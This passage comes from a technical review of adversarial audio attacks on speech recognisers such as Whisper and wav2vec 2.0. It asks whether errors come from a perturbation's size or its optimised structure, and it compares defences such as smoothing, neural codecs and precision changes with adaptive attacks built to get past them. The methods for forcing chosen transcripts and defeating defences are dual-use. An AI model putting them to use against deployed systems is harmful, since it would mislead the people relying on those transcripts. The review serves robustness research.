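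The attack succeeded on 52.9% to 100% of recordings, depending on the model, with mean SNRs between 26.6 and 41.3 dB. Each recording accounts for almost 6 percentage points, so small differences in success rate between models mean little. The multilingual models seem harder to control, though. Their mean SNRs were 27 to 37 dB, compared with 39 to 41 dB for the English-only models.

The success rates of the two largest multilingual models may be too high. Olivier and Raj state that an attack counts only if its SNR is above 30 dB, but they report mean SNRs of 29.5 dB for Whisper medium and 26.6 dB for Whisper large. Both means would be above 30 dB if every attack met this rule. A stricter count might lower both success rates, but a perturbation at 26.6 dB is still far too quiet for loudness alone to explain why the model outputs the attacker's chosen sentence.

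Perturbation size still limits what a targeted attack can do. The perturbations for Whisper large were on average about 15 dB louder than those for tiny.en. The optimiser determines which sentence the model outputs, but the perturbation needs enough energy to overcome the original speech.

Żelasko and colleagues inadvertently separated a perturbation's damage to the transcript from its control over the words when they played targeted perturbations to a different recogniser. Perturbations computed for Espresso made it output the chosen phrases with a WER of only 4.0%. When DeepSpeech 2 heard the same audio, it got 81.2% of the spoken words wrong, but its output had a WER of 99.5% against the chosen phrases. The attack on Espresso had started from a very high peak limit of 0.75, and Żelasko and colleagues suggest that this loudness could explain the damage to DeepSpeech 2.

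### When size is enough

An attacker who can make the sound very loud does not need optimisation to cause errors. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, an SNR of 0 dB for speech with the same RMS amplitude, broke both DeepSpeech 2 and Espresso.

Żelasko and colleagues conclude that no defence helped at peak limits of 0.1 and above, but their results include one partial exception. In that case, they trained Espresso on noisy speech and passed the incoming audio through a WaveGAN vocoder, a network that rebuilds the waveform from a spectrogram. The table shows the WER under the one-step attack.

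| Peak limit | Espresso, undefended | Espresso, noise training and vocoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65.3% | 7.7% |
| 0.1 | 108.0% | 70.4% |
| 0.2 | 105.0% | 101.5% |

At 0.01 the defence removes almost all the damage, which fits with the attack relying on a delicate pattern. At 0.1 it helps somewhat, but a transcript with 70% errors is useless, so the conclusion is right in practice. A vocoder may smooth away a pattern that exploits the recogniser, but it can't restore words that a loud sound has covered.

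The gap is also hard to interpret near total failure, when invented words make up most of the WER. When Żelasko and colleagues trained Espresso without label smoothing, the one-step attack at a limit of 0.2 gave a WER of 485.7%, or nearly five errors for every word spoken.

With noise alone, the word error rate (WER) can rise and then fall as the noise gets louder. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) tested Whisper models trained for Javanese and Sundanese at SNRs from 20 down to −20 dB. The tiny model, trained on clean Javanese speech, had a WER of 101% at 0 dB and 149% at −10 dB, but only 122% at −20 dB. Two noise levels about 14 dB apart therefore give a WER of 125%, so there is no single figure for how much louder noise must be than an adversarial perturbation to do that much damage. The model is an extreme case, since its WER was 60% even without noise.

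In the same experiment, a version of the tiny model trained on noisy speech reached a WER of about 100% at −5 dB instead of 0 dB. If an attack did equal damage to both versions, the gap at that error rate would be 5 dB larger for the noise-trained version.

### Why the same attack level hurts Whisper more than some CTC models

At an SNR of 40 dB, Olivier and Raj's attack gives Whisper a WER of 34% to 96%. At the same SNR, the attacks by Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues add at most 4 points to the WER of WavLM and wav2vec 2.0. One possible reason is that WavLM and wav2vec 2.0 are CTC models, whereas Whisper's decoder can carry a mistake forward.

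The best support for this explanation comes from Prescott and colleagues, who attacked both designs with the same number and size of steps. At ε = 0.001, PGD raised Whisper's WER by 33 points and wav2vec 2.0's by 6 points. Whisper's unusual training data is a less likely cause, because the SpeechBrain Transformer, which had a similar architecture but was trained on far less speech, was about as vulnerable as Whisper small.

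The ranking can reverse, however, as it did under PGD at a peak limit of 0.001, where WER was 46.4% for DeepSpeech 2, a CTC model, and only 7.9% for Espresso, an encoder-decoder. Label smoothing explains little of this gap, because Espresso's WER was still only 11.5% without it.

*TransferBreaker* also shows that some large CTC models break under fairly quiet attacks, so the design offers no general protection. The paper's attack is a version of PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. With an SNR of at least 27 dB, the attack gave two Whisper models WERs of 118% to 164% in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Two CTC models, wav2vec 2.0 XLSR and MMS, had WERs of 102% to 171%. The CTC models were already less accurate on clean speech, where their WERs were 13% to 38%. The attack may also have been up to 13 dB louder than one at 40 dB, so the results don't show that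 CTC models would fail at that level.

The decoding methods also differ. Olivier and Raj used beam search, which tracked five candidate transcripts at once, while Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues used greedy decoding, which takes the most likely symbol at each frame. Beam search usually improves accuracy, so it probably doesn't explain why Whisper did worse. None of these experiments changed the decoding method while keeping the model and attack fixed.

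Attack strength probably matters more. Olivier and Raj took 200 steps of up to a tenth of the perturbation limit each, which could total 20 times the limit. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues took 300 smaller steps, which add up to about 3.4 times the limit. A longer path gives the optimiser more chances to leave a poor starting region, though it doesn't guarantee a better attack. The objective can matter even more, as the difference between PGD-CTC and PGD-MSE on wav2vec 2.0 shows.

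Whisper can also look robust if the attacker optimises on a different model. *Hearing the Unspoken* computed perturbations on wav2vec 2.0 at 20 dB and tested them on other recognisers. HuBERT, another CTC model, reached a WER of up to 19%, but Whisper small stayed within about 1.5 points of its clean rate of 4%. The paper suggests that Whisper's decoder can use context to override a local disturbance. That may be true of perturbations made for another model, but when Olivier and Raj computed an attack on Whisper small itself, it was 20 dB quieter and raised the WER to 61.5%.

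Part of the difference at 40 dB may therefore come from the architecture, but we shouldn't treat all of it as evidence that CTC models are safer. Separating the causes would require attacking both designs on the same recordings at the same SNRs, and strengthening each attack until the error rate stops rising.

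## Disturbing or re-optimising a perturbation of fixed size

An attack differs from white noise of the same energy in spectrum, timing and direction, so comparing the two can't show which difference causes the errors. An experimenter can instead disrupt the fine structure of the attack's perturbation and transcribe the recording again. As long as this removes little energy, the error rate should stay high if the amount of added sound causes the errors, so a drop shows that the structure mattered.

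The test also works in reverse. Suppose a defence stops one perturbation from causing errors, and the attacker then computes a new one of the same size with the defence in place. If the errors return, they depend on which perturbation the attacker chose, since the size hasn't changed.

### Controls that keep the size and destroy the pattern

Five simple changes would leave the energy of a perturbation δ intact.

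| Change | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the sign of every sample | Peak, energy, spectrum, timing | Direction, which becomes the exact opposite |
| Reverse the samples in time | Peak, energy, overall spectrum | Timing and the shape of the wave |
| Shuffle the samples | Peak, energy | Spectrum and timing |
| Randomise the phase of each frequency | Energy, overall spectrum | Peak, timing and the shape of the wave |
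| Add δ to a different recording | Peak, energy, spectrum, internal timing | The match between δ and the speech |

In the linear model, a perturbation δ shifts a score by w·δ. Flipping the sign of δ moves the score just as far in the safe direction, so the errors should disappear. Shuffling the samples of an optimal 80,000-sample perturbation should typically reduce the shift by a factor of 283, to the size that random noise produces.

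The sign flip is the best of these controls because δ and −δ have the same peak, energy, spectrum and timing. Phase randomisation can raise the peak. If most samples of δ are at the peak limit, it produces something like Gaussian noise, with a peak more than four times higher. Moving δ to a louder or quieter recording changes the SNR, so the experimenter would have to rescale δ.

It may seem that a sign flip could make no difference to Whisper, which receives only the energy in each frequency band. But the energy depends on how the perturbation lines up with the speech. If the speech has amplitude X in some band, the perturbation has amplitude D, and θ is the phase difference between them, then

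energy = X² + D² + 2XD · cos θ.

When the perturbation's amplitude D is 1% of the speech amplitude X, or 40 dB lower, the cross term can change the energy by up to 2% in either direction, while D² adds only 0.01%. Flipping the perturbation's sign reverses the cross term's effect. In a band where the speech is almost silent, D² dominates and the flip does little. If a perturbation still did harm after a flip, it would probably be working by filling quiet bands with sound, which someone might be able to imitate without the model's gradients.

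No speech recognition study appears to have reported any of these five controls on an attack's perturbation. This is surprising, because flipping the perturbation's sign needs only one extra transcription per recording.

Researchers have applied similar operations to speech itself. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) reverses short windows of a spoken command, or randomises its phase, to make a different waveform with a similar spectrum. *Phase perturbation improves channel robustness for speech spoofing countermeasures* (2023) randomises phase in whole utterances to test detectors of fake speech. Randomising each phase over three quarters of a full turn raised the error rates of three detectors from 1–4% to 27–57%. Changing phase alone can therefore greatly affect a network, but neither experiment shows how scrambling only the perturbation's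 phase would affect an attack.

*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) varies the timing of the audio during optimisation, because the recogniser may divide the sound into windows differently when someone plays it aloud. This is indirect evidence that an ordinary perturbation's effect depends on its alignment with those windows, but the paper doesn't measure how much a shift weakens the perturbation.

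### Adding noise to an attack

Without these controls, the simplest evidence comes from adding random noise to an already attacked recording. This increases the amount of unwanted sound, so if the perturbation's size caused the errors, the transcript should get worse.

Dong, Yan and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial example devastation and detection on speech recognition system*, tried this on DeepSpeech. They give the transcripts for one sentence, which DeepSpeech transcribed as ten words from the clean recording. Under a targeted attack, the output was "this is an adversarial example". The WERs below count errors against the clean transcript.

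| Added noise | Clean recording | Attacked recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Random | 30% | 60% |
| Gaussian | 50% | 50% |

In a single example chosen as an illustration, adding Gaussian noise completely removes the attacker's sentence and leaves the attacked recording with no more errors than the clean one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the perturbation's size caused the harm.

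Dong and colleagues attribute the effect to the mixture of noise and perturbation no longer pointing in the perturbation's direction. Cheng and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their attack on speech language models, which worked despite faint noise, gradually failed as the noise approached the level of the perturbation.

In a linear model with weights w, adding noise η to a perturbation δ changes the output shift from w·δ to w·δ + w·η, so the perturbation's harmful effect remains. Noise can still break a targeted attack because the attacker keeps shrinking the perturbation until it only just works. Suppose the target sentence requires ten decisions, each barely across its boundary. If noise independently pushes each one back about half the time, the whole sentence survives about once in 1,024 attempts.

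Untargeted PGD doesn't shrink the perturbation in this way, but noise also reduces its effect. In Olivier and Raj's randomised smoothing experiment, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 lowered the WER of Whisper base under PGD at 40 dB from 80.4% to 21.4%. The noise also raised the clean WER from 3.4% to 9.6%, so the attack added 77 points without noise and 12 with it. With a standard deviation of 0.03, the attack added only 9 points, but the clean WER rose to 18.9%.

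For speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 is 26 dB louder than an attack at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, or 20 times its amplitude. Adding this noise removed most of the attack's damage, which is strong evidence against explaining the damage by the size of the perturbation.

The result also shows a limit of the linear model, which predicts that noise 20 times as large as an optimal perturbation would typically move a score only 7% as far (20/283) and so hardly interfere with the attack. The boundary near the attacked recording must therefore be far from flat. Perhaps PGD finds small regions of error that most noisy copies fall outside. The noise may also mask the perturbation in quiet frequency bands, where the perturbation would otherwise change Whisper's logarithmic spectrogram a lot. The experiment can't separate these two explanations,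 but in both the damage depends on where the perturbation's energy is.

Smoothing works on Whisper partly because Whisper copes well with noise. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* tested smoothing on DeepSpeech 2 without training the model on noisy speech. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 raised the clean WER from 8% to 72%. PGD at 35 dB then added 7 points instead of 55, but the final WER of 79% was worse than the 63% under attack with no defence. A smaller gap between clean and attacked WER isn't enough to show that a defence works, because the noise may have made recognition much worse for both.

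### The same audio with different rounding

Adding noise changes the sound as well as the attack. An experimenter can avoid this by leaving the audio unchanged and making a tiny change to the recogniser.

In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) changed the precision of the recogniser's arithmetic. Networks usually calculate with 32-bit numbers (FP32), which keep about seven significant digits. Two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, save time and memory but keep only about three digits or slightly fewer. A recogniser can switch between these formats with little loss of accuracy on ordinary speech.

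Pizarro and colleagues computed Carlini–Wagner attacks on 100 LibriSpeech recordings for each of four kinds of recogniser. They then transcribed the same attacked audio at other numerical precisions. The table covers recognisers trained and attacked at FP32. The attack columns give the WER against the attacker's sentence, where zero means complete success, and then the percentage of transcripts that differed from that sentence.

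| Recogniser | Clean WER, FP32 / BF16 | Attack, FP32 | Attack, FP16 | Attack, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC (wav2vec 2.0) | 2.04% / 2.05% | 0 / 0 | 6.4 / 28 | 25.7 / 83 |
| Recurrent encoder-decoder | 2.80% / 3.49% | 0 / 0 | 22.0 / 48 | 34.2 / 77 |
| Transformer | 2.15% / 2.17% | 0 / 0 | 24.9 / 35 | 44.4 / 57 |
| Whisper | 2.03% / 2.03% | 0 / 0 | 79.5 / 72 | 66.1 / 61 |

The perturbation is identical, sample for sample, in all three attack columns, so size, spectrum, timing and alignment can't explain why the chosen sentence so often disappears. The attack depends on details of the calculation that rounding alone can disturb.

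Pizarro and colleagues score the output only against the attacker's sentence, so their results don't show that the harm disappears as well. A recogniser that no longer outputs this sentence may return to the true transcript or write something else. The CTC recogniser at BF16 deviated from the target in 83% of cases but still got about three quarters of the target words right, so the perturbation clearly had a strong effect.

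When Whisper failed, it tended to get the whole sentence wrong. Its failed sentences averaged a WER of roughly 110% at FP16, compared with about 31% for the CTC recogniser at BF16. This fits with how Whisper's decoder tends to carry mistakes forward.

Carlini and Wagner saw a similar fragility when they changed how DeepSpeech chose its final text. An improved loss function let them quieten their perturbations from −31 dB to −38 dB relative to the peak of the speech, but they had tuned these perturbations for greedy decoding. With beam search, the output was often closer to the target than to the original sentence, though it didn't match the target exactly. Making the perturbations as quiet as possible left little margin for any change in the recogniser.

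These attacks are all targeted, and their sensitivity may come mainly from this lack of margin. An untargeted perturbation as large as the size limit allows would probably survive a change of rounding better.

### Moving a perturbation to another network

A larger change, known as transfer, is to play the attacked audio to a different recogniser. The perturbation again stays the same, but the new network may lack the details that the perturbation depended on in the original.

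Neekhara and colleagues optimised their universal perturbations on DeepSpeech and also tested them on a recogniser based on WaveNet, a convolutional network, using the same criterion for success for both.

| Peak limit (16-bit scale) | Average level relative to the speech peak | Success on DeepSpeech | Success on WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | −38 dB | 72.5% | 27.0% |
| 200 | −36 dB | 80.5% | 31.2% |
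| 300 | −32 dB | 89.1% | 42.1% |
| 400 | −30 dB | 88.2% | 63.3% |

At a limit of 300, the same sound succeeds on 89% of recordings with DeepSpeech and 42% with WaveNet, so much of its effect seems specific to DeepSpeech. But WaveNet may also tolerate added sound better in general, and Neekhara and colleagues don't report how WaveNet handled uniform noise at these limits.

The successes on WaveNet are just as ambiguous, because the two networks may share some weaknesses or the perturbation's spectrum may interfere with speech recognition in general. Success on WaveNet rises by 21 points between the last two limits, while success on DeepSpeech has already levelled off. Size therefore seems to matter more on a network that the perturbation was not optimised for.

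Researchers disagree about why adversarial perturbations often fail to transfer between recognisers. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputes an earlier explanation that emphasised differences between the models. It argues that the perturbations may be overfitted to DeepSpeech, and that more robust ones would transfer better. The paper cites CommanderSong, an attack that included random noise in its optimisation and transferred from the open-source Kaldi recogniser to the commercial iFlytek system. On either view, the harm a perturbation does depends on its pattern, which can be more or less specific to one network.

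Transfer works much better between closely related networks. In *TransferBreaker*, perturbations computed on public recognisers raised the average WER of the fine-tuned versions from 16.4% to 92.6%. The perturbations remained effective even against models with up to 1,000 hours of further training.

The defence proposed in that paper gives the clearest evidence about size. It includes training the new model on perturbations computed for the public one, which lowered the average WER under those attacks from 92.6% to 27.8%, even though the attacks' size limit was unchanged. The model learned to withstand particular patterns, although the training may also have made it more robust in general.

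### Removing an attack with a codec

Prescott and colleagues compared how well neural codecs and two conventional codecs, MP3 and Opus, remove attacks. A neural codec turns the audio into a series of vectors and replaces each with the nearest entry in a codebook, a fixed list of typical vectors. A second codebook approximates the error left by the first, a third approximates the error that still remains, and so on. This is called residual vector quantisation, and the number of codebooks is the codec's depth.

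This can erase an attack because a small change to the input may leave the codec's output unchanged. For example, if the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10, and the second contains −2, 0 and 2, the codec represents 7.3 as 5 + 2 = 7. If an attacker changes 7.3 to 7.4, the result is still 7. A third codebook with finer steps might preserve the change, so a codec with more codebooks reproduces speech more accurately but also lets more of the attack through.

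The table gives the results for PGD perturbations with a peak limit of 0.001, computed without regard to the codec. PESQ again measures sound quality, and STOI measures intelligibility.

| Codec | Whisper WER | Whisper PESQ / STOI | wav2vec 2.0 WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.46% | 4.12 / 0.997 | 10.06% |
| MP3 | 19.59% | 1.50 / 0.843 | 17.51% |
| Opus | 19.22% | 1.39 / 0.726 | 16.66% |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.53% | 2.47 / 0.924 | 5.67% |
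| DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.07% | 2.93 / 0.937 | 6.28% |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.94% | 3.33 / 0.960 | 5.17% |

Mimi lowers Whisper's WER from 38.46% to 8.94%, although its output sounds less like the clean recording than the attacked audio does. Opus distorts the speech far more and still halves Whisper's WER. Total distortion evidently doesn't determine the error rate.

However, a codec is a poor control for size. It may scramble the perturbation while preserving its energy, or it may remove the perturbation and add other distortion. Prescott and colleagues don't measure how much of the original perturbation survives. If the codec removed most of it, we would expect a lower error rate whether the perturbation's size or its structure had caused the errors.

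The codec's own distortion also complicates the comparison between recognisers. MP3 and Opus help Whisper but raise the WER of wav2vec 2.0 by about 7 points. The attack had harmed wav2vec 2.0 much less, so removing it could help less, and heavy compression probably introduced more errors than it prevented. MP3 used 8 kilobits per second and the other codecs about 4.5, so the neural codecs' advantage doesn't come from a higher bitrate.

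### When a defence only hinders the attacker

A low error rate under attack may mean that no perturbation within the size limit is very harmful, or that the attacker failed to find one that is. A defence can cause this failure by making the gradients useless, without making the recogniser any safer.

Quantisation can make the gradient zero. In the codec with two codebooks, for example, moving the input from 7.3 to 7.4 leaves the output at 7. An optimiser that relies on this gradient gets no direction from it, even though moving the input past 7.5 would change the output to 8. Random noise makes the gradient vary with each draw, and it may point in a misleading direction.

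If an attacker computes a perturbation without considering the defence, and the defence then removes the harm, that perturbation must have depended on structure the defence disturbed. Other perturbations of the same size might still succeed. To find out, a tester needs an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account when optimising the perturbation.

Pizarro and colleagues overcame the precision defence with an adaptive attack that optimised perturbations for all three number formats at once. In tests on German recordings with CTC recognisers, every attack produced the exact target sentence. The average segmental SNR was 17.4 to 18.8 dB, compared with 19.0 to 20.0 dB for the original attacks, so the attacker needed only 1 to 2 dB more noise. The change of rounding had disrupted one perturbation, but others of almost the same size still worked.

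Stronger constraints force the attacker to use a larger perturbation. Pizarro and colleagues also combined the precision check with a detector that measures how uncertain the recogniser is about each token. To evade one version of this combination, the attack had to lower the segmental SNR to between −0.5 and 3.6 dB, which made the perturbation about as strong as the speech in a typical frame.

It is less clear how well adaptive attacks overcome smoothing. Olivier and Raj don't state whether their attack on Whisper averaged its gradients over the added noise, so part of the improvement from 80.4% to 21.4% could come from poor gradients. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) tested this directly on DeepSpeech 2. Its defence transcribes 16 noisy copies of the input and takes a vote on each word. The table compares PGD using one noisy gradient per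 step with PGD using the average of 16.

| SNR of the attack | WER, no defence | Defended, single gradient | Defended, averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 dB | 63% | 29% | 34% |
| 30 dB | 89% | 39% | 46% |
| 25 dB | 100% | 54% | 60% |
| 20 dB | 100% | 66% | 70% |
| 15 dB | 100% | 90% | 92% |

At 35 dB, the defence lowers the WER by 34 points against the weaker attack, and an attack that averages the gradients recovers 5 of those points. Most of the protection remains, which suggests that smoothing does more than hinder the optimiser. An even stronger attack might recover more.

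The paper is inconsistent about which version of the defence it used here. The table's label gives a standard deviation of 0.02, but the text gives 0.01. The results for averaged gradients are also identical to those listed elsewhere for a third version, which filtered the noise instead of training on it. The comparison is still useful if both attacks faced the same version.

Smoothing and noise training forced targeted attacks on DeepSpeech 2 to use larger perturbations. Without a defence, the attacker could make the model output a chosen sentence at an average SNR of 27 dB. With the defence, the average SNR fell to 14 dB for noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 and to 8 dB for 0.02. The re-optimised perturbation had to be up to nine times larger in amplitude, and even then the output didn't match the target perfectly.

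### Three attacks on the same codecs

Prescott and colleagues did the most to distinguish a real defence from a failed attack. They compared three versions of PGD that use the same update rule and peak limits and differ only in how they compute the gradient.

Non-adaptive PGD ignores the codec during optimisation. BPDA+EOT uses the codec to compute the output, but computes the gradient as if the codec left its input unchanged. It also averages over slightly noisy copies of the input. SoftVQ-PGD replaces each choice of the nearest codebook entry with a blend of entries, weighted towards the nearer ones. The blend changes smoothly with the input, so it provides a usable gradient. Prescott and colleagues restore the ordinary codec before measuring the final error rate, so the smooth version can't inflate the result.

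Under non-adaptive PGD, codecs appeared to work best at an intermediate depth. The error rate was often lowest there because a codec with very few codebooks damaged the speech itself, while one with many preserved too much of the attack.

The codecs appeared even more robust under BPDA+EOT. At a peak limit of 0.005, Whisper's WER was about 7% with each of the three neural codecs at the depths in the earlier table. Non-adaptive PGD had produced higher WERs, 10.53% with EnCodec and 11.07% with DAC, at a limit of only 0.001. The adaptive result can't be the worst that an informed attacker could do, because the attacker could ignore the codec and reuse the smaller perturbation. The adaptive test used half as many recordings, but the difference is well outside the reported uncertainty for both codecs.

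A second check is whether the loss rises during the attack. If the loss hardly changes over, say, 100 optimisation steps, the low error rate shows only that the search got stuck, and a tester shouldn't count it as robustness. If the loss rises substantially and the transcript stays correct, the defence has passed a more serious test.

BPDA+EOT failed this check. Its loss rose only modestly, even at larger peak limits, while SoftVQ-PGD made much more progress against both recognisers. SoftVQ-PGD optimises its loss through a smooth imitation of the codec, so progress on that loss alone doesn't show that it is a better attack. But it also generally produced the highest error rates with the real codec at a peak limit of 0.005.

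With SoftVQ-PGD, most of the advantage of intermediate depths disappeared. Errors increased substantially at shallow and intermediate depths, and adding codebooks often lowered the error rate or made little difference. DAC with Whisper was an exception. Intermediate depths had seemed best mostly because the codec disrupted perturbations that were made without accounting for it.

This comparison also bears on the effect of size, because the error rate changes considerably with the quality of the gradient even though the recogniser, codec and peak limit stay the same. The perturbations could still differ somewhat in energy under the shared peak limit, but Prescott and colleagues don't report by how much. They also used the same choices for the smooth approximation across all codecs and depths, and caution that the resulting error rates aren't worst-case estimates. A better-tuned attack could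 raise the error rates further and change the depth trend again.

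## Whether systems that withstand noise also withstand attacks

Training changes the recogniser itself, unlike defences such as smoothing, which change the input. If noise and attacks both did harm because of how much sound they add, a recogniser trained to tolerate more noise should also tolerate larger attacks. If it tolerated more noise but not larger attacks, that would be evidence against size as the explanation.

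Some improvement against both noise and attacks is consistent with either explanation of the failures, perturbation size or adversarial optimisation. If training moves a flat boundary twice as far from a recording, noise and attacks must both double in size to cross it, yet the attack can still be a hundred times smaller than the noise. The most useful comparison is between how much more noise the recogniser tolerates and how much louder an attack has to be, both measured in decibels.

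Comparisons between finished systems are also hard to interpret, because the systems usually differ in size, architecture and training data. Training one architecture several times, changing only the training audio, gives better evidence of cause.

### Adding noise during training

Pizzi and colleagues ran this experiment on a wav2vec model with CTC, two sequence-to-sequence models with recurrent layers, and a Transformer. They trained each on 100 hours of clean LibriSpeech recordings, although the wav2vec model started from a network pretrained on more speech. One version of each model used no augmentation, and a second also used speech slowed down or sped up by 5%. A third used the speed changes plus reverberation and background recordings at random levels.

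They then ran 300 Carlini–Wagner attacks on each of the 12 trained models, with up to 3,000 steps per attack. In the table, a lower segmental SNR means the attacker needed a louder perturbation.

| Model | Training | WER in noise | Attack success | Segmental SNR of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec | Plain | 5.39% | 100% | 18.54 dB |
| wav2vec | Speed | 5.06% | 99.6% | 14.08 dB |
| wav2vec | Speed, noise, reverberation | 5.12% | 100% | 18.28 dB |
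| Sequence-to-sequence 1 | Plain | 19.52% | 88.3% | 9.34 dB |
| Sequence-to-sequence 1 | Speed | 20.02% | 86.0% | 9.47 dB |
| Sequence-to-sequence 1 | Speed, noise, reverberation | 11.51% | 74.0% | 6.69 dB |
| Sequence-to-sequence 2 | Plain | 21.08% | 98.3% | 19.37 dB |
| Sequence-to-sequence 2 | Speed | 20.02% | 99.6% | 18.84 dB |
| Sequence-to-sequence 2 | Speed, noise, reverberation | 14.35% | 96.0% | 15.93 dB |
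| Transformer | Plain | 19.91% | 100% | 28.89 dB |
| Transformer | Speed | 19.47% | 100% | 27.23 dB |
| Transformer | Speed, noise, reverberation | 18.85% | 100% | 27.59 dB |

Robustness to noise carried over to attacks most clearly in the first sequence-to-sequence model. The full augmentation lowered its WER in noise from 19.52% to 11.51%, removing about three quarters of the harm from noise. Attack success fell from 88.3% to 74.0%, and the average perturbation became 2.7 dB louder, or about 36% larger in amplitude. Attacks on the second sequence-to-sequence model needed perturbations 3.4 dB louder, but 96% still succeeded.

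Failed attacks may account for part of the change in loudness. The averages cover all 300 attempts, and the attacker makes a perturbation quieter only after it succeeds. If failed attempts stayed near their starting volume, more failures would lower the average SNR even if the successful attacks were as quiet as before.

The conclusion by Pizzi and colleagues that noise augmentation improves resistance to attacks "across the board" is too broad for these results. The augmentation made attacks on the Transformer only 1.3 dB louder and those on the wav2vec model 0.3 dB louder, and every attack on both still succeeded. But these two models aren't good evidence that robustness to noise fails to carry over to attacks, because the augmentation barely improved their performance in noise. Only the two sequence-to-sequence models improved much in noise, and both also became somewhat harder to attack.

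The result for the wav2vec model trained with speed changes alone is harder to explain. Attacks on it had to be 4.5 dB louder than on the plain version, a bigger change than noise augmentation produced in any model, yet its WER in noise hardly changed. When the training also included noise and reverberation, the advantage disappeared. The added noise may have cancelled the benefit, or the difference may be due to chance in one training run. Pizzi and colleagues list one trained model per condition, and their significance test compares attacks on different recordings, so it can't rule out chance differences between training runs. If such differences can reach 4.5 dB, the gains of 2.7 and 3.4 dB are less certain than 300 attacks per model would suggest.

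The noise-trained recognisers of Żelasko and colleagues show a similar pattern. Noise training removed 85% of the harm that Gaussian noise did to DeepSpeech 2, but only 16% of the harm from the one-step attack and 14% from PGD. For Espresso, it removed all the harm from noise, 67% from the one-step attack and 31% from PGD. These percentages understate the benefit where an attack is much stronger than it needs to be, because such an attack can lose several decibels of effectiveness and still ruin most words.

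### Whisper and a recogniser trained on far less speech

Whisper became tolerant of noise through training on a large and varied collection of recordings, with no noise deliberately added. Olivier and Raj compared it with the SpeechBrain Transformer, which has a similar architecture but was trained on LibriSpeech. The small.en model is the closest match in clean accuracy among the English-only Whisper models. It has 244 million parameters and a clean WER of 1.9%, compared with 165 million and 2.4% for the SpeechBrain model.

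| Added sound | Whisper small.en | SpeechBrain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise, 0 dB | 46.1% | 89.1% | 43.0 points |
| PGD, 40 dB | 53.9% | 63.2% | 9.3 points |
| PGD, 35 dB | 67.2% | 75.9% | 8.7 points |
| PGD, peak limit 0.0015 | 66.0% | 81.6% | 15.6 points |
| PGD, peak limit 0.005 | 78.7% | 93.0% | 14.3 points |

Olivier and Raj conclude that Whisper's training brings no improvement against untargeted attacks. That fits the multilingual Whisper small, which is within 2 points of SpeechBrain at both SNRs, but it is slightly too strong for the English-only small.en. With 75 recordings, we can't be sure of a 9-point difference, but small.en does better under all four attacks.

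At 40 dB, Whisper's 9.3-point advantage under attack is equivalent to about 3.5 dB, since the WER of small.en rises by 2.7 points for each decibel added to the attack. The equivalent for its 43-point advantage in noise is unknown because Olivier and Raj tested only one noise level. The steepest noise curve that Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues measured, for babble, rose by about 6 points per decibel. At that rate the advantage in noise would be about 7 dB, and with a gentler slope it would be larger, so probably no more than half of the improvement carried over to attacks.

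The results for targeted attacks are mixed. The attacks succeeded on all 17 recordings with SpeechBrain and on 14 with small.en, but the average perturbation was 3 dB quieter on small.en.

Within the Whisper family, however, noise tolerance predicts resistance to PGD almost perfectly. The nine models rank in the same order by WER in white noise as by WER under PGD at 40 dB, except that the adjacent models base and base.en swap places. Larger models do better on both measures. From Whisper alone, one might conclude that whatever protects against noise also protects against attacks.

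Model size is a simpler explanation, because it could improve resistance to both noise and attacks without one kind of resistance causing the other. The SpeechBrain comparison supports this. Its models are much closer in size and differ mainly in training data, and a large advantage in noise comes with only a small advantage under attack.

More training data may still help against some attacks. Olivier and Raj also attacked the part of Whisper medium that identifies the spoken language, using perturbations at 45 dB and 100 recordings in each of seven languages. The WER exceeded 100% in Armenian and Lithuanian, for which Whisper had little training data. In well-represented languages such as English and Italian, the attack raised the WER by 16 to 60 points. But Whisper is less accurate on languages with less training data even without an attack, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect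 of data on vulnerability.

### What Speech Robust Bench ranks

*Speech Robust Bench* allows a comparison across many more designs. Shah and colleagues tested 114 conditions, including noise, attacks, echo, accents and changes of pitch. They measured harm as the rise in WER over clean speech, but scored ordinary perturbations and attacks differently.

For an ordinary perturbation, Shah and colleagues divide the rise by a difficulty score, so that mistakes on nearly clean audio count more. The score comes from PESQ and a neural network, both of which predict how people would rate the sound. They rescale both to an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 25. The mildest resampling has a difficulty of 14.4 and Gaussian noise at 0 dB has 100.9, so an error in the first counts seven times as much as one in the second. That factor has no clear meaning, because the rescaling puts zero at an arbitrary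 point.

For attacks, they report the rise in WER without dividing it by sound quality, because each recogniser receives its own perturbations and the division would adjust each one differently. The noise and attack averages are therefore in different units, and only the rankings are comparable.

A single category can dominate the ordinary average. Canary, a recogniser from NVIDIA, has the worst average of six models on Spanish, at 120.3, almost entirely because it scores 699.9 on accented speech. Without that category it would come second. The overall average is also a poor measure of tolerance to noise because accents and pitch changes add no sound to the recording.

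The nine English models in the main comparison rank differently under ordinary perturbations than under PGD. Whisper large-v2 does best under ordinary perturbations but fourth best under PGD. The large wav2vec 2.0 does worst under ordinary perturbations but best under PGD. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is about −0.3. This is weak evidence because it comes from only nine models, and leaving out Whisper base changes the correlation to −0.6.

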